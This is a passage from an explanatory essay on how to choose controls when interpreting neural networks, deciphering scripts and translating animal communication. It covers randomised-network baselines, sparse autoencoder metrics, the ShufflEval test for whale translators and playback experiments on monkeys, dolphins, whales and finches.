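Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, as it processed their names. This time the randomised copies kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts from for each word fragment, and only the later layers were random. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and by the final layers, probes on the trained model predicted location clearly better than probes on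 the randomised copies.

So the model had learned some geography, but much of it was already in the embeddings, before the first layer. A comparison with fully random networks would not have shown this, because it would have removed what the embeddings had learned along with what the layers had learned.

### Explanations as estimates

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. They should also report how much the answer changes with different data or settings, and which alternatives their evidence rules out.

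Beating random networks is only a small part of testing an explanation, because several explanations may beat them equally well, as with the XOR network. Suppose a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. Deleting either neuron leaves the behaviour intact, so "only A matters" and "only B matters" both look correct. A researcher should report both explanations or find an experiment that separates them. For example, forcing A on while the input is 0 turns the output on, which wouldn't happen if only B mattered.

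One objection is that such failures are specific to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. But according to the paper, most fixes so far, such as limiting how much a probe can memorise, have been statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case. Engineers who care only whether an explanation is useful also need a baseline, since a technique that improves a model's behaviour may work just as well with a random direction.

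The paper sensibly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, though this exemption is easy to apply too broadly. Raj's project began as a casual question to a chatbot, but it needed stronger controls by the time he announced it as a decipherment.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

SAEs are an important case because researchers often judge them by automatic scores. One common score measures how well a written description of a feature lets another model predict where the feature is active. Others measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds the original activations.

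Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores differ between trained and untrained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies they randomised in several ways. In many settings, both kinds of score were similar for the trained and random models.

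The first version of the paper, from 2025, was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title is more careful, because the result is about the scores and doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

One reasonable defence of the SAEs is that text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network preserves much of it. If the word "bridge" always produces similar activations, an SAE can find a feature for it, and "the word 'bridge'" correctly describes that feature. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned something about bridges.

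Heap and colleagues therefore recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient, routinely including random models for comparison, and measuring how abstract features are. Abstractness matters because a random network has no obvious way to connect different inputs about the same subject. It is much harder to explain how an untrained network could produce the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to both text and pictures, than a feature for a single word.

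Accurate rebuilding is also weak evidence because an SAE can rebuild activations while missing most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations made from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

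### Matching the control to the claim

As with the surrogates for whale calls, a good control changes only what the claim is about.

| Claim | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the signs matters | Shuffle the signs within each seal | The signs on each seal |
| The seals are in Tamil | Use languages that cannot be right | The seals, the rules and the size of the name lists |
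| The signs record a language | Use emblems that record none | The text lengths and sign frequencies |
| The network learned a property in training | Randomise all the weights | The architecture, the inputs and the method |
| The later layers add to what the embeddings hold | Randomise only those layers | The embeddings |
| The probe isn't just memorising | Give each word an arbitrary label | The network and the type of probe |

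A randomised control can make an ordinary result look remarkable if it changes too much, as jitter did with the whale calls, or hide a real effect if it changes too little. For instance, a randomised model that keeps its trained embeddings may match the original on a property that the original did learn, because the embeddings already contain it.

The control also needs as much effort as the original reading. If Raj spent weeks adjusting his rules until the Tamil names fitted but only an afternoon trying Japanese, he would underestimate how well his method can fit a wrong language. It helps to choose the control and the passing score in advance, because researchers may be tempted to keep trying controls until the reading they favour scores higher than one of them.

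A label usually contains several claims, and each needs its own control. Comparison with a random network can help show that training produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but not whether the right label is "Golden Gate Bridge", "suspension bridges" or "San Francisco landmarks". To choose between those labels, a researcher would have to test the feature on texts about the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz.

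## Can a translation be judged from the translation alone?

If a program turned sperm whale codas into English, nobody could check its output against a correct translation, or against drawings like those on the tripod tablet. Project CETI uses machine learning to study sperm whale communication. In *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (2025), three of its members, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, propose a test that needs only the English output. The test, ShufflEval, adapts the shuffle test, an older way of measuring whether a text is coherent.

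### Fluent inventions

The main danger is that the program makes up its translations, which researchers call hallucination. This is hard to spot because language models write fluent English whether or not it matches the source. Paradise and colleagues had three OpenAI models translate a Wikipedia article from Santali, a language of eastern India. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on living alongside wild animals, GPT-4 a treatise on the Sarna religion, and GPT-5 an account of a disused railway line in the city of Patna. The article is about the railway, but someone who knows no Santali couldn't tell that from the three translations. A program that describes a language model's activations in English could mislead its readers in the same way.

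A judge that sees only the English translation can give high scores to bad translations. When GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini translated whole articles, a judge without a correct version gave more than 94 per cent of each model's translations at least 90 points out of 100. GPT-4o-mini came out slightly ahead. But many of its highly rated translations scored 0 when the judge could compare them with the English version of the article.

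### The shuffle test step by step

1. Divide each recorded exchange into segments, such as the turns of the different whales.
2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Put the translated segments in a random order, and ask a judge whether this or the original order reads more naturally.
4. Repeat with other random orders, and record how often the judge prefers the original.

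A judge that can't tell the two versions apart will choose the original half the time, for a score of 0.5. Paradise and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and ten random orders for each text. They ran each comparison twice, with the versions swapped, because some models tend to choose whichever version comes first.

Here are two possible translations of an exchange with four turns:

| Turn | Faithful translation | Invented translation |
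|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is the calf? | The water is cold. |
| 2 | With my sister, near the surface. | I can hear a ship. |
| 3 | Is she feeding it? | My mother is asleep. |
| 4 | No, she is only guarding it. | There are squid below us. |

Four segments have 24 possible orders, so there are 23 alternatives to the original. Nearly all of them make the faithful translation less coherent, because "No" has to follow a question and "it" has to follow a mention of the calf. If the judge prefers the original to 22 of the 23, the score is 22/23, or 0.96. The invented sentences make about as much sense in any order, so their expected score is 0.5.

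The test depends on translating the segments separately. A model given all four turns at once could invent a coherent story about a ship, and shuffling would damage that story as much as it would a faithful translation. A model given only one turn at a time can't make turn 4 answer an invented turn 3, so any connection between them has to come from the source. When GPT-4 translated the Santali article one paragraph at a time, its output moved from a famine in Lanka to the International Day of the Disappeared and then to the interpretation of dreams. GPT-3.5's translation included the fable of the crow and the water pot. GPT-5's stayed on the subject of the railway, though it got some details wrong.

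One exchange is still weak evidence, because an invented translation has a 1 in 24 chance of reading best in its original order and could score anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 invented translations, the average score would fall between roughly 0.44 and 0.56 about 95 per cent of the time. An average of 0.6 would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Trials on human and invented languages

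Paradise and colleagues tested ShufflEval itself, not a whale translator. They used languages with existing English translations to see whether it rates the same translators more highly as an ordinary comparison with a reference does.

They first took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little data available, including Lao, Tulu, Yakut and Sanskrit. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-4 then scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the English Wikipedia article on the same subject.

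They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens, hoping to imitate the gap between human and animal communication. The speakers of one language can reverse their sense of time and hear replies in advance, and those of another converse through rock using neutrinos. GPT-5 wrote ten short texts in each language, with English translations. The translators received a long description of the language and its speakers, and worked sentence by sentence.

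These are the correlations between the shuffle scores and the reference scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| | Wikipedia languages | Alien languages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the translators' averages | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Comparing the languages' averages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia translations the correlation was only 0.54, partly because the English articles aren't exact translations of the articles in other languages and ten random orders give a rough score. The test seems good at ranking translators over many texts but much less reliable for a single text.

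A high score on the shuffle test also doesn't mean that a translation is good. The weakest translators of the Wikipedia articles averaged about 0.8 on the test, but only about 30 out of 100 against the references. Wikipedia articles usually define their subject first and then turn to its history, so a translator that recognises little more than the opening definition can still help the judge. An average can also hide the difference between languages a model translates well and those it can hardly translate at all.

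### How a program could learn without parallel texts

Translation programs usually learn from parallel texts, which give the same passages in two languages, as the Rosetta Stone does. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when a program could learn to translate without them. For whale calls, they define a correct translation as what a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' language would produce. Where English has no suitable words, she might give only "(something about echolocation)".

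The program needs a prior, which assigns each English text a probability based on how plausible it is as a translation. It then compares many possible translators and keeps the one whose translations are jointly most probable. A language model can supply a rough prior because it has learned facts as well as grammar. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

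Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a whale that has just returned from a reef with many sea turtles. If the translator turns "reef" into "ocean basin" in one paragraph but not in the next, GPT-3 rates the text about 10,000 times less likely than the correct translation. If the translator makes the mistake in both, the text is consistent but still about 1,000 times less likely than the correct one, presumably because turtles don't gather in deep basins. The researchers argue that, across enough translations, inconsistent or implausible text will expose a wrong translator.

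They illustrate how meanings could emerge with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

The English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small shrimp-like animals). "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is "shark", which makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring. Without the first Welsh sentence, the other two would fit "herring eat mysids" and "salmon eat herring" equally well.

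Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model, in which each language is a network of such facts. With high probability, the share of sentences that the program mistranslates is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of English words for animals, r is the number of words in the unknown language, and m is the number of recorded sentences. The average number of facts per word, d, measures the language's complexity. The agreement between the two languages' facts, α, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

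More recordings shrink only the second term. The first remains even with unlimited recordings, because some words may play interchangeable roles in the network. Doubling d halves the first term, and halving α quadruples it. At the same level of agreement, a complex language is therefore easier to translate than a simple one, because each word has more connections that a wrong translation can violate.

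A second model doesn't require sentences to be built from words, only that both languages exclude some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error then depends on the number of bits needed to specify the translator, relative to the amount of material and the share of texts that are nonsense. This closely resembles Shannon's unicity distance, with the translator as the key and the excluded nonsense as the redundancy. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of translators no method could do much better.

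These results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on artificial data and presented the two models as illustrations, not as accurate descriptions of language. Shannon's worry about the Martians also applies. A language model learns about whales from human writing, which may be a poor guide to what whales would tell each other.

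*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tested translation on codes that pairs of AI agents had developed in a game. One agent saw a picture and sent six symbols, which the other had to use to pick that picture out of ten. A program learned to translate the messages into English using the messages and a separate collection of English captions. Its translations captured the main objects but not all the details. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the wording of reference texts, translations from the best game averaged 9.2, against 0.07 for random messages.

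That is well above chance but poor by the standards of ordinary machine translation. The program also had a big advantage over any whale translator, since the captions described the same kind of pictures as the messages. Translations of the most varied messages had the lowest BLEU score of the four games, 6.1. This doesn't quite fit the theory, although variety isn't exactly what d measures.

### Recordings against experiments

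Paradise and colleagues add a theoretical argument that recordings alone may be enough in the early stages of learning to translate. They assume a finite set F of possible translators and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a translation looks. For ShufflEval, the loss is the share of shuffled versions that the judge prefers to the original. If a researcher picks the translator with the lowest average loss on m independent recordings, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected loss on new recordings exceeds that of the best translator in F by no more than

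√(2 ln(|F| / δ) / m)

Suppose specifying a translator takes 1,000 bits, so that F has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, and let δ be 0.01. The gap is then at most 0.1 with 140,000 recorded exchanges and at most 0.05 with 600,000.

Paradise and colleagues compare this with experiments on the animals. They assume, in the experiments' favour, that each one can reveal a full bit of information about which translator is best, so a thousand would be enough to find it. If an experiment costs as much as 2,400 recordings, a quarter of the money for those thousand experiments would buy 600,000 recordings and bring the researcher within 0.05 of the same result. They also count harm to the animals as a drawback of experiments. In one study they cite, male sperm whales broke off feeding dives when they heard killer whale calls.

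The cost ratio is only an illustration, and 600,000 exchanges is far more than Sharma and colleagues had. Their dataset contained 8,719 codas, and an exchange contains several. Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments may be worth more once translators are fairly accurate, or when researchers need to make fine distinctions or ask what an animal would do in a situation they haven't recorded.

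A more basic problem is that the theorem takes the loss as given. It guarantees only that a translator with a good shuffle score on old recordings will probably score well on new ones, not that its translations are right.

### Wrong translations that pass

If a translator always confuses calves with squid and feeding with eating, the faithful translation above becomes "Where is the squid?", "With my sister, near the surface", "Is she eating it?" and "No, she is only guarding it". This translation gets the subject of the conversation wrong, but it still reads best in the original order. The shuffle test can't detect the mistake because the original and shuffled versions contain the same wrong words, so any oddness in those words affects both equally.

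The prior in the earlier theory would do better here, because over many conversations the "squid" would drink milk and grow up into whales, which a language model would rate as improbable. Paradise and colleagues do recommend combining ShufflEval with other measures. But a translator that swapped "sister" and "brother" might never produce anything implausible. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a similar puzzle, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. *SILICA* (2026), a test of how well models work out artificial languages, handles this by certifying which answers the evidence settles. This is possible only because the test draws on a limited set of possible languages, which whale biologists don't have.

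A translator can also pass by picking up only the order of the segments. Paradise and colleagues give the example of segments that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator that got only the numbers right might score perfectly, though they reply that anyone who read the translations would notice. In whale exchanges, coda duration is a less obvious clue to order because it drifts smoothly. Where codas were getting longer, a translator could render short ones as remarks about the morning and long ones as remarks about the evening, and the translation would appear to follow the course of a day. The risk grows if developers train a translator to maximise its shuffle score, since training would reinforce any such shortcut. A useful control would be a translator that receives only the duration of each coda. If it scored as well as the real one, the score would be no evidence that the real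 one had picked up anything beyond duration.

Correct translations can also fail the shuffle test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" Shuffling barely changes this conversation, so even a perfect translator would score about 0.5. They therefore treat a low score as inconclusive. Sperm whale codas have some sequential structure, but whales often call over one another, which makes their exchanges harder to divide into turns. Some segments may also be impossible to translate on their own, such as a reply whose meaning depends on the question.

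The judge's standard for a coherent conversation comes from human writing. Whales might answer before the question, or repeat themselves for reasons that no human text reflects. The alien languages were meant to address this, but GPT-5 invented the languages, wrote the texts and judged the translations. It also recognised the original order of the correct English versions 94 per cent of the time, so these aliens tell things in an order that makes sense to a model trained on human text, however strange their biology is. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about animals whose communication isn't ordered that way.

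For signals that are too simple for the shuffle test, Paradise and colleagues suggest adding other observations, such as video or records of the animals' positions and feeding. These could also expose some consistent mistakes. If a coda is about a calf, whales should probably use it more often when a calf is nearby, and that pattern would be hard to reconcile with translating the coda as "squid".

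## What does playing a signal back to the animals show?

Recordings alone can't show that a call caused what the animals did next. If monkeys run up trees whenever one of them barks in a certain way, they may be reacting to the bark, or they may have seen the same leopard as the caller. Biologists separate these explanations with playback experiments, in which they play animals a recorded or synthetic call and compare the response with the response to control sounds.

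### Alarm calls without a predator

The best-known playback experiment is by Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*. They worked with wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. Vervets give short tonal calls when they see leopards, low staccato grunts for martial eagles and high-pitched "chutters" for pythons. The researchers hid a loudspeaker, played one of these calls when no predator was about, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after. They did this 88 times. The table gives the number of trials in which at least one monkey on the ground responded in each way:

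| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The monkeys' responses suit the way each predator hunts, and since no predator was visible, the differences between the rows must come from the calls. Leopard calls sent monkeys up trees in only 8 of 19 trials, which is four times as often as snake calls did but less consistently than the usual retelling suggests.

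Seyfarth and colleagues tested whether alarm calls expressed only how aroused the caller was, as some biologists thought. If so, the monkeys' responses should have depended on features such as the calls' length and loudness. The researchers made long and short versions of each call, averaging 3.7 and 0.3 seconds, and ran a second set of trials in which all the calls were about equally loud. They also used calls from males, females and juveniles. The three patterns of response remained distinct.

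### What a playback has to rule out

Animals react to almost any sudden noise. After every type of alarm call, the vervets looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings. A researcher who compared leopard calls only with silence might have mistaken this behaviour for a response to leopards. The three alarm calls were good controls for one another because they came from the same equipment in the same places.

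Researchers also need several recordings of each type of call. Suppose a biologist plays one recording of an alarm call to 20 groups of monkeys and one recording of a contact call to 20 others, and 16 groups flee from the first but only 4 from the second. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it shows only that monkeys respond differently to these two recordings. The first might be noisier, or come from a monkey that the others fear. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeats of one recording as independent evidence about a whole type of call. Seyfarth and colleagues used each recorded call only once, with a few exceptions.

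Whoever scores the responses should not know which sound the animals heard. An observer who knows it was a leopard call may count a few hesitant steps towards a tree as an escape.

Animals also habituate, meaning they respond less and less to a repeated sound. *Female harbor seal (Phoca vitulina) behavioral response to playbacks* mentions an early experiment on Weddell seals in which later playbacks got weaker responses. The vervet researchers never played calls to the same group twice within 24 hours. Researchers can also use habituation to test whether animals treat two calls as different. They play one call until the listeners ignore it, then switch to the other. If the listeners respond again, they must have noticed a difference. If they ignore the new call too, they may be treating the two as equivalent, provided that other tests show they can hear the difference.

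### Dolphins that answer to their own whistle

Each bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle early in life and uses it much more than any other dolphin does. Dolphins respond to the whistle's pattern of rising and falling pitch even when researchers synthesise it to remove the caller's voice. *What's in a voice?* describes the usual test, in which dolphins turned more towards a speaker when it played the signature whistles of relatives than when it played those of unrelated dolphins they knew. The dolphins showed no sign of recognising the caller by voice when they heard non-signature whistles.

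Dolphins occasionally copy each other's signature whistles, which might be a way of calling a companion by name. King and Janik tested this on wild dolphins off the east coast of Scotland in *Bottlenose dolphins can use learned vocal labels to address each other* (2013). They followed a group by boat, picked out a signature whistle as the dolphins produced it, and usually played back a synthetic copy. Other groups heard control whistles, and no group took part twice. Five people who didn't know which sound a group had heard then rated how closely the group's whistles over the next minute matched it.

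| Whistle played | Trials | Trials with a matching reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a group member's signature whistle | 12 | 8 |
| Whistle from the same population | 12 | 2 |
| Signature whistle of an unfamiliar captive dolphin | 10 | 0 |

If replies were equally likely after copies and unfamiliar whistles, the chance that all eight replies would follow copies would be about 1 in 650. For the familiar whistles, the chance of a difference at least this large in favour of copies would be about 1 in 55.

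King and Janik couldn't tell whether the whistle's owner had replied or a companion had copied the whistle. They argue that it was the owner because the dolphins produced 22 matching whistles in 12 minutes, or 1.83 a minute, while wild dolphins normally copy about 0.2 a minute. Twelve of the 22 came from the only two trials in which the researchers had to use natural recordings instead of synthetic copies. Without those two trials, the rate is one a minute, still about five times the normal rate.

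The familiar whistles were an imperfect control. King and Janik could not confirm that any of them were signature whistles, and they had recorded at least the natural ones from other groups. But the group had been using the copied whistles shortly before the playback. Dolphins might simply answer whistles their group is currently using. Playing a group one of its own recent non-signature whistles would test this possibility.

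Even if the whistle's owner did reply, we don't know what it understood. King and Janik leave open whether dolphins that copy a whistle are thinking of a particular companion or have only learned that the sound makes that companion come.

### An alarm and a question?

Biologists have studied the dolphins of Sarasota Bay, Florida, since 1970. Laela Sayigh was playing sounds to them through a loudspeaker to test whether they recognise voices when she heard several respond with the same non-signature whistle. Her team has since identified 22 shared types of non-signature whistle. At least 25 dolphins have produced the type called NSWA, and at least 35 have produced NSWB.

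The team now plays these whistles to free-swimming dolphins and films them with drones. Sayigh, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, gave these early results:

| Whistle played | Trials | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The dolphin's own signature whistle | 21 | Approached in 76% of the trials where observers could see the response |
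| NSWA | 8 | Avoided the speaker in all 6 trials where observers could see the response |
| NSWB | 8 | Varied, and in 2 trials the dolphin produced NSWB itself |

The researchers suggested that NSWA is an alarm and NSWB a "query" that dolphins produce when they hear something unexpected. Sayigh told Kemeny (2025), in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?*, that the team jokingly called NSWB the "WTF" whistle. In one trial, the speaker played two closely bonded males their own signature whistles as they swam together, and the researchers heard NSWB in return.

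Six avoidances in six trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because dolphins might avoid any strange whistle. If they did so half the time, six out of six would happen by chance once in 64 sets of trials. If they did so 80 per cent of the time, it would happen about once in four. The dolphin's own signature whistle is a poor control for this possibility because it attracts dolphins. NSWB is a better control because it is also a shared whistle and did not consistently drive them away.

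Later work has weakened this result. The 2025 preprint of *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* reports only that a majority of responses to NSWA were negative. Sayigh (2026), in *How dolphins communicate*, writes that NSWA "often" makes dolphins swim away, and expects no non-signature whistle to get the same response every time. In the preprint, dolphins also responded more strongly when the sound reaching them was louder. Jason Bruck, a biologist outside the team, pointed out to Kemeny that a dolphin might swim away because the whistle was an alarm, offensive or too loud. Sayigh calls the alarm interpretation a reasonable starting hypothesis, which seems right.

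The query reading is harder to test because it predicts that different dolphins will respond differently, which might also happen if NSWB had no fixed meaning. But Sayigh and colleagues suggest that males should be keener than females with calves to investigate something unfamiliar. If they fix that prediction before the next trials, confirming it could count as evidence for the query reading.

This work won the first annual Coller-Dolittle Prize, which gives US$100,000 for progress towards two-way communication with animals. The Jeremy Coller Foundation described the work as evidence of a possible language-like system in *Researchers Awarded $100,000 for Identifying First Evidence of Possible Language-like Communication* (2025). Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, told Kemeny that treating the whistles as words was a big stretch at this point.

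### One whale and one recording

In August 2021 a humpback whale known as Twain exchanged calls with researchers on a boat in Alaska for about 20 minutes. McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues played one recording of a "whup", which biologists think is a contact call, 38 times, and Twain called 36 times (*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*, 2023). They played the first three whups at random times and timed the rest to fit her calls.

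Observers who didn't know what the speaker was playing noted how the whale moved and breathed. From their notes, McCowan and colleagues divided the encounter into engagement, agitation (when she gave wheezy, forceful blows) and disengagement (when she moved away). Her response times were 9.9 times more likely to match those of the playback during engagement than during agitation. The researchers concluded that she had taken part intentionally.

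Twain was probably responding to the sound. The hydrophones picked up no whups in the 20 minutes before the playback, and she called only three or four more times after it stopped. It is much less clear that this was an exchange, because if a person waits for a whale to call before playing a recording, calls and playbacks will alternate even if the whale ignores the recording. A useful control would be to play the recording to another whale at exactly the times used with Twain, regardless of what that whale did. If its calls matched the playback equally well, the matching would not be evidence of an exchange.

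The encounter also involved just one whale and one recording, so the 36 calls are not 36 independent pieces of evidence about humpbacks. McCowan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is one event. They reran part of the analysis on 1,000 randomised versions of the data, but this can't show how other whales would behave. On other days they had played 15 archived recordings, and none led to an interaction. They suggest that whales respond better to recent calls from whales they know. That may be true, but they formed the idea to explain the encounter with Twain, so that encounter can't confirm it.

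James Crutchfield, who helped run the playback, analysed the same encounter separately in *Twainspotting* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2023). The paper found that the recording, made the day before from a group that included Twain, was probably of Twain herself, though confirming this would require calls from other whales for comparison. The speaker failed to reproduce the lowest frequencies, so the call may have sounded like that of a smaller, younger whale. Observers had seen Twain with a calf two years earlier. She could have been answering herself, a companion or what sounded like a calf, and we can't tell which from her 36 calls. Crutchfield and Jurgens say the available statistical tools can't determine whether the exchange was a conversation.

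### Sperm whales and synthetic codas

Biologists have rarely played codas to sperm whales. Luke Rendell and Hal Whitehead reported one such experiment in the 2005 paper *Coda playbacks to sperm whales in Chilean waters*. In 2007, Deecke reviewed four decades of playback to marine mammals and found that field experiments on toothed whales were largely limited to bottlenose dolphins and belugas.

More playbacks could strengthen the evidence about codas. According to *Individual, unit and vocal clan level identity cues in sperm whale codas*, vocal recognition requires that calls differ between callers, that listeners can tell the calls apart, and that listeners treat callers differently. The paper supports the first with recordings and the third with data on which whales spend time together. Playback could test the second. It could also help show whether the coda variations that researchers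 have found using AI mean different things to whales, which "remains to be seen", according to Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*.

A program could supply sounds for such an experiment. In *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) took a model that others had trained on music and trained it further, first on animal sounds and then on about 10,000 coda recordings. The resulting model can produce variations on a real coda or turn other sounds into coda-like clicks. They call the second ability acoustic translation and stress that translating meaning is a separate, more ambitious goal. They evaluated the synthetic codas with a statistical measure of audio similarity and listening tests with marine biologists.

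Synthetic codas could help avoid pseudoreplication, because researchers could play many different examples of one coda type. They could also let researchers change one feature at a time. To find out whether whales respond to rubato, for instance, a researcher could play series of codas that differ only in whether they gradually lengthen, and measure whether the whales' own codas lengthen too. Moving the clicks in a real recording might be a simpler way to change timing, though. A model like WhAM seems more useful for changing the sound of the clicks.

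The marine biologists' opinions can't establish whether the codas sound real to whales. If whales ignored a synthetic coda, the altered feature might be irrelevant or the imitation might be bad. Researchers would also have to play unaltered real codas to check that whales respond to the loudspeaker at all. The boat could also affect the whales' behaviour. Bassi (2026) reports in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* that several Caribbean sperm whales shortened the gaps between their clicks and favoured one click pattern when vessels were around. Trials with the boat present and the speaker silent would show how much of a response is due to the boat.

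### Learning from a finch's mistakes

Many calls cause no obvious response, so playing them back in the wild may reveal little. Julie Elie, a biologist at Berkeley, avoided this problem by training zebra finches to answer questions about their calls. Her work won the 2026 Coller-Dolittle Prize, and the foundation describes it in *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026).

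Elie sorted the birds' calls into 11 types, using their sound and the situations in which birds gave them. She then taught finches to press a button that played a call. Each day, only one type of call earned them seeds. A bird could wait for the seeds if it heard that type, or interrupt the playback and move on if it heard another. The birds quickly learned which type earned seeds. Their choice to wait or interrupt comes fairly close to the yes-or-no answers that Quine's linguist got by asking "Gavagai?"

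A bird could succeed at this task just by learning what the rewarded calls sound like, so its correct answers can't show whether meaning matters to it, but its mistakes might. If it sorts calls by sound alone, it should confuse the ones that sound alike. If meaning also matters, it should also confuse calls with similar meanings, even when they sound different.

| Pair of calls | Sound | Meaning | Did the birds confuse them? |
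|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance and short-distance contact calls | Very different | Similar | Yes |
| Short contact call and short alarm call | Very similar | Different | No |

These pairs are good evidence because sound and meaning predict opposite mistakes. Another of Elie's examples is weaker. According to Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches' vocabulary*, the birds also confused aggression and distress calls. But her computer program, which used only sound, couldn't always tell those calls apart either, so the birds might have confused them because they sound similar.

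The foundation concludes that calls produce "mental imagery" of their meaning, which is more than the errors show. Finches could mix up the two contact calls just because they may associate both with the same situations or feel much the same when they hear either one. The experiment does show that the birds group calls by something besides sound, and that this grouping resembles Elie's.

### Informing, commanding or arousing

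Suppose a monkey hears a call and climbs a tree. The call may signal that a leopard is near, or it may work like an order to climb. It may also just frighten the monkey into climbing.

Fright alone doesn't easily explain the vervet results, because different calls led to different actions however long or loud the calls were. The results also count against interpreting the eagle call as an order to make one fixed movement. When they heard it, monkeys on the ground sometimes ran into cover, while monkeys in trees ran out of the trees in 5 of 17 trials. Both responses would still fit an order such as "hide from above".

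An experiment with Diana monkeys in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast makes it more plausible that alarm calls inform listeners. These monkeys often live alongside Campbell's monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards and eagles. Researchers played a Campbell's monkey alarm call to Diana monkeys, followed a few minutes later by the sound of a leopard or an eagle. The Diana monkeys responded less to the predator if the earlier call had warned of it, as if they already knew it was there. General fright can't easily explain this, because it should have affected responses to both predators. The calls might still be orders, though, if monkeys that had just made their response to leopards were less inclined to make it again.

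Arousal is a more serious rival explanation in whale research. Bowers (2018) played the calls of mammal-eating killer whales, baleen whales and the listeners' own species to ten pilot whales and four Risso's dolphins. The strong responses all followed a subset of killer whale calls that had several non-linear features, the kind of irregularity that makes a scream sound harsh. Bowers suggests that these features convey information about the risk of attack, but the animals may simply find harsh sounds alarming. Playing equally harsh sounds that don't resemble killer whale calls would help to distinguish between these explanations.

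Biologists often describe calls like the vervets' as functionally referential. This usually means that animals give the call mainly in one kind of situation, and that listeners who hear it without seeing the cause respond as if they were in that situation. "Functionally" means that the call works like a word that refers to something, whatever is going on in the animals' minds. *Food Calls in Common Marmosets, Callithrix jacchus* applies this idea to food. In one test, all seven marmosets that inspected a cup did so sooner while hearing one type of food call than while hearing another type or background noise. The analysis left out four others that never inspected the cup.

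Rendall (2021), in *Aping Language*, says the vervet paper prompted many searches for meaning, and later syntax, in animal calls. The results were more modest than many had hoped. Snowdon, looking back after 40 years, finds clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species. Fischer, in another retrospective, concludes that primate communication has less in common with human speech than many scholars expected.

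Listeners can get specific information from unspecific calls, which makes functional reference harder to establish. A monkey that hears a general alarm and remembers seeing a leopard nearby may climb a tree. Listeners can also learn from something nobody sent as a message, as a firefighter does when inferring a fire from smoke. An appropriate response therefore can't show that the call itself specifies a leopard or that the caller meant to warn anyone. This seems a good reason to study callers and listeners separately. It doesn't undermine the vervet result, because the monkeys responded differently to different calls with no predator present.

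Playback also can't show how specific a call's meaning is. A vervet would climb a tree whether the call meant "leopard", "big cat" or "dangerous animal on the ground". The things that prompt the calls are better evidence. Adults gave 64 per cent of 122 well-documented alarm calls to leopards, martial eagles, pythons and baboons, while infants also called at warthogs, pigeons and falling leaves. Labels for a language model's features raise the same problem. Changing the model's activations is better at showing that a feature has an effect than at showing how specific its label should be.

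### When a playback does harm

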